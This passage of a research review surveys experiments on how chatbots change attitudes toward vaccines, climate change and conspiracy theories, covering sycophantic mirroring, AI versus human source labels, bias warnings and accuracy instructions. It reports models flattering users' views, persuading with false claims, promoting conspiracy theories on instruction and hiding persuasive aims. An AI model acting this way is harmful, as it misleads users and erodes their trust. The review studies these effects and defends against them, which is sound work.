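The effect on confidence may extend beyond politics. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This is only indirect evidence about vaccines, because there is no scientific consensus on who is right in a personal conflict. In the small study of opinionated chatbots described earlier, people changed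 their opinions about as often with a chatbot that always agreed as with a balanced one. But that result does not show whether those who kept their opinions became more certain of them.

Rathje and colleagues deliberately set up the agreeable chatbots in their experiments to be agreeable. In Timoneda's test, most systems did very little to match their answers on climate change and vaccines to the user's views, so the experiments probably overstate the effect of asking a chatbot a typical question about vaccines. The experiments may better reflect systems that match users' views more closely, or conversations in which a chatbot has given in to the user.

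The simple Bayesian model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how mirroring could change attitudes on vaccines. The examples below use its formula, shift = k × (x − p). The weight, k, is set at 0.1, and the view each answer supports, x, is taken to be the answer's score in Timoneda's test multiplied by ten.

| Person's prior rating of vaccine safety (0–100) | Answer | Change in rating |
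|---|---|---|
| Strong sceptic, 20 | Firm answer, 99 | +7.9 |
| Strong sceptic, 20 | Grok's average for strong sceptics, 52 | +3.2 |
| Moderate sceptic, 45 | Firm answer, 99 | +5.4 |
| Moderate sceptic, 45 | Grok's average for moderate sceptics, 37 | −0.8 |

The prior ratings are invented, so the exact figures mean little. But the pattern shows that a mirrored answer can still move a strong sceptic towards the evidence, because it is less sceptical than they are. The main harm is that it moves them less than a firm answer would. Moderate sceptics are at more risk of moving away from the evidence, since a mirrored answer may be more sceptical than they are.

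The table leaves out changes in certainty. If agreement makes people surer of their view, as it did in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, they will give less weight to the next message, including one from their doctor. The table also gives both answers equal weight, although people may well trust the agreeable one more.

Rathje and colleagues attributed the increase in how extreme and certain users' views were to one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If the same holds for vaccines, a chatbot could tell worried parents that their concern is understandable without hardening their views, as long as it also gave them the evidence they hadn't asked for.

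## Does what people already think of AI change the effect?

Most experiments have not found that believing a message comes from AI makes it more persuasive, although some researchers expected people to resist chatbots less than human persuaders because machines seem neutral. In one experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, this belief made the message less persuasive. Telling people that a chatbot is biased against them, or is trying to persuade them, weakens its effect but does not remove it.

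In the Bayesian model described earlier, people who distrust a source are more uncertain about its message, so they give it less weight. In the earlier example, doubling that uncertainty from 30 points to 60 would cut the weight from 0.1 to about 0.03.

### Why a machine might meet less resistance

A vaccine sceptic may suspect that a doctor who argues with them wants to win, looks down on them or supports the other political party. A chatbot has no party or social standing, so the sceptic may feel less need to argue back and less embarrassment about conceding. People may also assume that whatever a machine produces is objective, a mental shortcut that psychologists call the machine heuristic.

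Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) describes four experiments that support part of this idea. Participants read a message that argued against their own view, so supporters of vaccines read a case against vaccination. The wording was the same whether participants thought AI or a person had written it. Those who thought it was AI were more open to the message, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side. But people can be open to an argument without changing their minds, and greater openness to a case against vaccines is not obviously a benefit.

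Some people seem to distrust AI as a source from the start. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people judged news attributed to AI as negatively as news from outlets on the opposite political side.

### The same chatbot with a human label

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis on 554 people from the US and the UK who had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Each participant described a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. An LLM summarised it in a sentence, and they rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the sentence was true. Anyone who rated it below 50 could not continue.

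The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. Two groups debated Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds, and the model was instructed to reduce participants' belief. One of these groups knew it was talking to an AI, while the other thought it was talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make this believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. A second copy of the model rewrote the replies in a human-sounding style for both groups, so that only the label would differ. The third group talked to the LLM about their experiences with the fire department.

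| Conversation | Average change in confidence | Share who ended below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, AI label | −7.1 points | 12% |
| Debate, human label | −12.9 points | 18% |
| Unrelated topic | +0.8 points | under 1% |

The AI reduced belief even when people knew it was an AI, but it reduced it much more when they thought it was human. The 5.9-point gap between the labels has a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 9.2. The difference between 12% and 18% could be due to chance.

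Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. The difference was 0.68 points on a 7-point scale, and each extra point of perceived neutrality went with a further fall in confidence of 5.65 points:

0.68 × 5.65 ≈ 3.8

That is about two thirds of the gap between the labels. But Ballot and colleagues measured neutrality after the debate, so people may have considered their partner neutral because it had persuaded them. Participants also found the AI more threatening to their freedom to decide and to their self-image.

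The human label's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, apparently about a third of the human-label group. If those people's confidence had fallen by 7 points, as it did in the AI-label group, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of 6. If it had not changed, the gap would have been less than 2. However, including people who doubted the label would not measure how well it works when people believe it.

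The experiment ended with the debate, so it does not show how long the change lasted. It also did not measure whether people became more favourable to the vaccine or more willing to have it.

### Why did another team find no difference?

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to choose a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, and to debate it with GPT-4o for two rounds. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two groups of participants.

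Some people in the "expert" group doubted that they were talking to a human. At the end, 45% of the group wrote something showing that they thought the expert was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. These doubts would have weakened any effect of the label, but the result was the same when Boissin and colleagues excluded the people who suspected an AI. The people who suspected an AI also changed their beliefs about as much as those who thought the expert was human.

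Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI when the topic is health, and some research on health messages fits this. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice more credible when it appeared to come from a licensed nurse than from AI, although whether the advice matched their expectations mattered more. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect.

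The preference for human sources also appears outside health. In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans discussed a false or unsupported belief, usually a political one, with GPT-4o, thinking they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert or another participant. The supposed expert reduced their certainty significantly more than the supposed participant did, but the supposed ChatGPT did not. The difference may reflect respect for experts more than distrust of AI, since ChatGPT did about as well as an ordinary person.

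Another possible explanation is personal relevance, since a conspiracy theory about a vaccine that people have to decide whether to take probably matters more to them than one about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. But neither team compared people by how much the belief mattered to them. Psychologists also disagree about how relevance should change the label's effect. According to some well-known theories of persuasion, people who care about an issue pay more attention to the arguments and less to who makes them, so the label should have mattered less for COVID-19.

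Ballot and colleagues also suggest that disappointing experiences and negative news coverage have made people more suspicious of AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment from July 2026 in which 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them about one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one, so any increase in suspicion had not stopped a chatbot from changing people's views. The experiment can't show whether a human would have persuaded them more, because nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI even without the label.

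Even in written messages, where the author is harder to guess, AI has not shown a clear disadvantage. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans were given an AI-written message about one of four policies, including geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and importing medicines. Support changed by about 1 point less when the message was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human expert, though the true difference could be anything from 3 points less to 1 point more. Older people did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers chose little-discussed policies so that people would be easy to persuade, so the study is weak evidence about firm vaccine sceptics.

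No study has directly tested any of these explanations. To find out whether health is the reason, researchers would need to randomly assign both the label and the topic in the same experiment. The choice of participants may also matter. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, who may distrust technology companies as well as drug companies.

### Warnings about bias and persuasion

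In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested more directly whether trust matters, by changing it among 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed it with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to persuade participants truthfully.

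Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- no information;
- a general note that AI systems can be biased;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party the person opposed;
- a stronger version of that warning, with facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with a politician from that party.

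Agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who received no warning. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder party warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The confidence interval for the stronger warning's effect is 16% to 40%. Among people who had held the false belief strongly, 34% abandoned it completely without a warning and 22% did so after the stronger warning.

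The percentage loss may be an underestimate. Everyone in the study held a false belief and discussed it with the chatbot, so regression to the mean could explain part of the fall in agreement in all four groups. For example, if agreement would have fallen by 0.3 points without the chatbot, then the chatbot itself lowered it by 0.9 points when there was no warning, and the stronger warning removed 0.34 points of that effect, or 38%.

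The loss was somewhat larger among Democrats than among Republicans, possibly because more Republicans already thought ChatGPT was biased against them. But the difference was not significant, and the experiment was too small to compare the parties reliably. People who received the stronger warning stayed interested in the conversation, and they wrote more and argued more.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the chatbot's effect shrank by a larger amount when they told people its purpose. One group saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which included changing their opinion and hiding that aim. Support in that group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. People who had opposed the policy were angrier and argued back more in their heads, but the disclosure didn't increase these reactions more among opponents than among supporters.

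General warnings seem to do less. In the German sunscreen experiment, a disclaimer about unknown data sources barely changed how much people trusted the chatbot. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a warning reduced people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. To be effective, a warning may need to give people a reason to think that the chatbot they are using is working against them.

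### Would the warnings matter for health and the environment?

DiGiuseppe and Robison's six topics were government budgets, rent control, immigration and jobs, trade deficits, tax cuts and buying American goods. They expect similar effects on other political topics and perhaps weaker ones on subjects that have little to do with politics. Climate change and COVID-19 vaccines divide Americans by party, so a warning about political bias could plausibly reduce a chatbot's influence on both. The warning would probably matter less for microplastics or sweeteners. A claim that the plastics or food industry had paid the chatbot's developer might have a larger effect on those topics, but the experiment did not test that.

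Views on climate change and vaccines may also be harder to shift. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), an article about the experiment with three labels, reports that the conversations weakened most of the false beliefs tested, but not Republicans' beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

### Do people who trust AI change their minds more?

Experiments with labels and warnings show the effect of changing people's impression of a source, but not whether people who already trust AI respond more to it. To test that, researchers need to measure trust before the conversation and check whether attitude change varies with it.

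The limited evidence is mixed. In *Artificial Influence?*, ChatGPT's effect did not vary significantly with how objective and knowledgeable people thought AI was. In Ballot and colleagues' AI-label group, people who thought more highly of AI's ability to discuss their beliefs changed more (a correlation of 0.33), but they gave that opinion after the debate. The debate itself may have changed their opinion, raising it for some people who were persuaded and lowering it for some who lost the argument.

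The same problem affects *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. People who believed their debate opponent was an AI moved closer to the opponent's position than those who believed it was human. They may have been more willing to agree with an AI, or they may have decided the opponent was an AI because they agreed with it.

Most participants in such studies are also using the chatbot for the first time, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out. Outside experiments, many people use the same one for months. Someone who has had good recipes and useful tax advice from ChatGPT may give its answer about a vaccine more weight than a participant would give an unfamiliar chatbot's answer.

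### Chatbots that offer opposing views on climate change

Wang found that people who rejected the scientific consensus on climate change considered ChatGPT's verdicts less credible. They might trust a chatbot more if it also presented their side. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) tested a scripted chatbot that offered eight news headlines about climate change, half supporting mainstream views and half opposing them. Participants had to choose at least four articles and read short summaries.

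In both studies, people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than people with weak ones did, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

| Study | Conspiracy belief | People | Trust in the chatbot (1–7) | Intention to use one like it (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conspiracies in general | High | 84 | 5.48 | 5.86 |
| 1: conspiracies in general | Low | 93 | 4.39 | 4.05 |
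| 2: climate conspiracies | High | 23 | 5.54 | 6.09 |
| 2: climate conspiracies | Low | 35 | 4.54 | 4.91 |

The second study is more relevant because the two groups in the first did not differ significantly in whether they believed humans cause global warming. But the second study included only 23 people who strongly believed in climate conspiracies. The published figures suggest the true gap in trust could be between about 0.5 and 1.5 points. Age may explain part of the gap in the first study, where the group with strong conspiracy beliefs was much younger and perhaps more comfortable with chatbots.

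These results don't show that people trusted the chatbot because it was a machine, since no group received the same articles from a website or a human editor. People with strong conspiracy beliefs may just have liked seeing their views represented. In the first study, they chose mainstream articles about as often as other participants did, but spent less time on three of the four.

Dubey and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their views on climate change. Showing equal numbers of headlines for and against climate action also misrepresents the science, so a chatbot that gained sceptics' trust this way could leave them less accurately informed.

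## What in an answer changes minds, and does it have to be true?

Factual claims and arguments that address a person's own reasons cause most of the change in people's views, at least in conversations about conspiracy theories and politics. They don't have to be true. Chatbots have raised belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as they have reduced it, although an instruction to be accurate made one model much worse at promoting them. None of the main experiments tested attitudes on sweeteners or microplastics, topics on which accurate information can support more than one conclusion.

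### Removing one ingredient at a time

Several features of a chatbot conversation could change someone's mind, including evidence, friendliness, apparent neutrality and length. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these one at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 US adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their confidence in a one-sentence summary of the belief from 0 to 100, as in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, then discussed the belief with GPT-4 and rated their confidence again.

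In the standard version, GPT-4 argued against the belief with reasons and evidence. The other seven groups each had a version with one change.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief | Difference from the standard version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 | |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Told the AI to be brief, which halved its word count | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
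| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Told the AI not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Asked people to rate the belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Left people's own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |

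The differences take account of people's starting beliefs, so they don't exactly match the averages.

Removing facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. When instructed not to use them, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. Its conversations contained an average of 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other groups. The instruction removed evidence, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most.

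The chatbot version that only informed people is the closest to everyday use. It was much less warm than the standard version but reduced belief just as much. However, the researchers had told it to supply facts and counterarguments, which an ordinary chatbot may not do unless the user asks.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so some of the other ingredients may matter a little. For instance, a warning made no significant difference in this experiment, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions halved its effect on political attitudes. The results may not conflict, because half of the standard effect is about 5.5 points, and the interval for the warning includes a loss that large.

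The order of the questions also mattered little. In earlier experiments of this kind, people wrote out their evidence before rating their belief. If writing made them temporarily surer, part of the later fall in belief would be a return to normal. But people who gave their rating first started at a similar level (82.5, compared with 80.5) and changed by a similar amount. The order could explain less than half of the effect, and quite possibly none of it.

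Conversation may not be essential either. In a second experiment with 903 people and GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person, and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. Regression to the mean therefore explains very little of the fall. The single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true share could be from 58% to 100%.

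The effect did not vary significantly with how strongly people had believed the theory. Everyone had started at 50 or above, so this compares firm believers with milder ones and does not include sceptics. Trust in AI made some difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined three experiments in which 2,594 people had rated their trust before the conversation, which avoids a weakness of several studies in the previous section. Each extra point of trust on a 7-point scale went with an effect about 2 points larger. Even people with fairly low trust changed by over 10 points more than an untreated group.

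### Detail and confidence

If facts matter, answers with more of them might be more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 US adults to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions before and after reading an AI-written answer to each. Low-detail answers contained one source and one key fact, while high-detail answers contained at least two sources, two key facts and two statistics. The tone was hesitant ("might"), neutral or emphatic ("without a doubt"). These levels of detail measure content more directly than the index of formal style that Xue and colleagues weakly linked to later attitudes.

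Wu and colleagues distinguished between changing sides and changing the strength of a belief. Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 and could not choose 50, so anyone who crossed the middle had changed sides. The researchers called this a belief switch. They measured how far people moved towards the AI's position as

belief shift = a × (later rating − first rating)

where a is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. Suppose the AI says that a claim is false. Someone who drops from 80 to 55 has shifted by 25 points without switching sides, and someone who drops from 55 to 45 has switched sides with a shift of only 10. A study that counted only switches would miss the larger change.

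When the AI's tone was hesitant, more detail moved people an estimated 3.7 points further towards its position and more than doubled the odds of a switch. The effects of detail did not differ significantly with the other tones.

| Tone of the answer | Average shift towards the AI's position |
|---|---|
| Hesitant | 10.6 points |
| Neutral | 15.6 points |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points |

A neutral tone also produced more switches than a hesitant one. An emphatic tone did not produce significantly more, perhaps because some people find it pushy. People moved away from the AI's position most often after reading hesitant answers, which may be partly because they trusted those answers less.

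People with stronger initial beliefs changed them less, as the Bayesian model predicts for people who are more certain. A ceiling effect could also explain some of this among people who already agreed with the AI. Views shifted more on factual claims (15.4 points) than on opinions (10.9 points). The AI's answers to the factual claims were always correct, so the experiment could not test whether detailed falsehoods persuade people equally well.

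### Why AI beat expert human persuaders

The amount of information also seems to explain why chatbots can be more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with laypeople, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. In text conversations about UK policies, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so the difference did not come from being told which it was.

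The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours studying how it had beaten them (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. But they reduced the persuasive effect by only 4.2 points, from about 14, so the AI could still persuade people with far fewer claims. This helps to explain why shorter answers were not detectably less persuasive in *Just the Facts*, where they contained only a third fewer claims (18 instead of 26). If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, that difference would reduce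 the effect by about 1.5 points, too little for the experiment to detect.

More information doesn't always help. In Sehgal and colleagues' HPV trial, the chatbot with longer replies did no better than a shorter official text.

The AI's advantage over humans was larger among people fairly opposed to a policy (8.7 points) than among those fairly supportive (3.7 points), though supporters had less room to increase their support. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

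Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Are false claims as persuasive as true ones?

In the same experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, accounting for 89% of the variation in persuasion between 13 groups compared with 75%. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). These are correlations, but they suggest that people could not easily tell which claims were false.

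Using false information on purpose doesn't seem to make an answer more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), telling a model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

People may not learn to recognise an unreliable chatbot just by using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an AI that argued for the right or the wrong answer. The AI was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer only among people who were already very confident in their own answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to distrust an AI that was always wrong. Without this feedback, it still persuaded them 48% of the time. People who ask a chatbot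 whether sweeteners are safe rarely get such feedback.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) directly compared arguments for true and false conclusions. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

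| Experiment | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims in its case for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| 3: GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as effective when it argued for a theory as when it argued against one. There was no untreated group, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain. For example, if belief would have fallen by a point without the AI, its effect would be a point larger than measured when it argued for a theory and a point smaller when it argued against one.

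The truth's one advantage was that it more often produced large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguments against a theory apparently led some people to abandon it, while arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that it had some merit.

### What an instruction to be accurate did

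Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about 60%, but did not significantly weaken its arguments against them. This compares separate experiments, not randomly assigned groups, but the difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI didn't argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. The published figures imply that belief still rose by about 8 points in the rest.

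Mostly accurate statements can still mislead people. An AI can select suggestive facts, leave out context or put two true statements side by side so that they imply a false conclusion. Checking each claim separately would not catch this.

The fourth experiment used newer models, though developers have since replaced them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when the researchers told them to argue for a theory. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but many had not done so.

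In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by at most 9 points, even with models that had strongly increased belief. People may be more cautious about what they say publicly than about what they privately believe.

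### Warnings and later corrections

Detailed corrections reversed the increase in belief. After a conversation that promoted a theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that the AI had probably given them false information, and another AI rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. But the correction came immediately and addressed the specific claims each person had read, which rarely happens in everyday life. Participants also knew by then what the researchers considered true.

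*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* compares a warning before a misleading article with a correction after it. Across two experiments, 1,223 Americans read either a neutral article or a misleading one, written with ChatGPT, that claimed tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The misleading article influenced people's answers about the economy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human.

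The first experiment tested a general disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes and a longer warning that AI can be biased and invent facts. Neither reduced the article's influence. The second experiment added a 77-word correction, which said that much of the article's evidence was wrong and described the main criticisms of the policy.

| Intervention in the second experiment | Effect on the article's influence |
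|---|---|
| Warning beforehand | No significant reduction (d = 0.25) |
| Correction afterwards | Significant reduction (d = 0.36), but some influence remained |
| Both | No detectable influence remained |

The difference between the correction and the warning was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting people works better than warning them. With about 100 people in each group, it was also too small to rule out a small remaining influence after either one. The researchers suggest that the warning made people suspicious without giving them enough knowledge to find the errors, whereas the correction supplied some of that knowledge.

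Warnings about persuasion may work better than warnings about mistakes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people. Some of them read a short warning that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue, and this helped protect them against persuasion. Unlike a disclaimer about errors, such a warning applies to answers that are accurate but selective.

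Corrections from a chatbot may not help people recognise new false claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real and discussed them with an AI. Their accuracy improved by 21% with the AI's help, but after four weeks their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small and used headlines with pictures, so it is only weak evidence about people who regularly ask chatbots about health.

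### Do these findings apply to vaccines and climate change?

The findings probably apply best to false beliefs about vaccines and climate change, such as the belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism or that the sun explains recent warming. As with many conspiracy theories, the evidence against these beliefs is strong, and a chatbot can address the reasons a person gives. Consistent with this, tailored conversations weakened people's reservations in Czarnek and colleagues' climate trial, while a general text did not.

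The importance of facts may also explain why official leaflets did about as well as chatbots in the HPV trials. A leaflet can't be tailored to each parent, but many parents share the same few worries, and a good leaflet covers them. A chatbot should have a larger advantage when people's reasons are unusual or hard to predict.

Facts may be less effective at changing attitudes that rest on values or feelings. The smaller shifts on opinions in Wu and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this, although other differences between the two tasks could also explain them.

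Information that changes attitudes may not change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that groups who felt they had learned more changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but were no more likely to act. Giving people information about the issue was one of the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to change behaviour. Other kinds of information may change behaviour more. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI tell people what a donation to Save the Children would achieve, and these people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had an unrelated chat. The chatbot in the Chinese HPV trial told parents about prices, clinics and booking, and it increased appointments without clearly changing attitudes.

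### What if the evidence is unsettled?

Telling a chatbot to be accurate favours the scientific consensus on vaccines and climate change because most of the relevant facts support it. The instruction protects less against misleading answers about microplastics and sweeteners, where a chatbot could give a one-sided case for either view without saying anything false. On aspartame, for example, it could mention only the cancer agency's classification or only the accepted daily limit, and a slanted question could determine which one it mentions.

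Nobody has repeated the accuracy experiments on these topics, so the size of the risk is unknown. A useful test would randomly assign people to read the worrying facts, the reassuring ones or both, and measure their concern and confidence. It could also vary the tone. Hesitant answers moved people least in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but some hesitation is appropriate when the evidence is uncertain. If a study measured only attitude change, such an answer would look ineffective even if it gave people a more realistic idea of how much scientists know.
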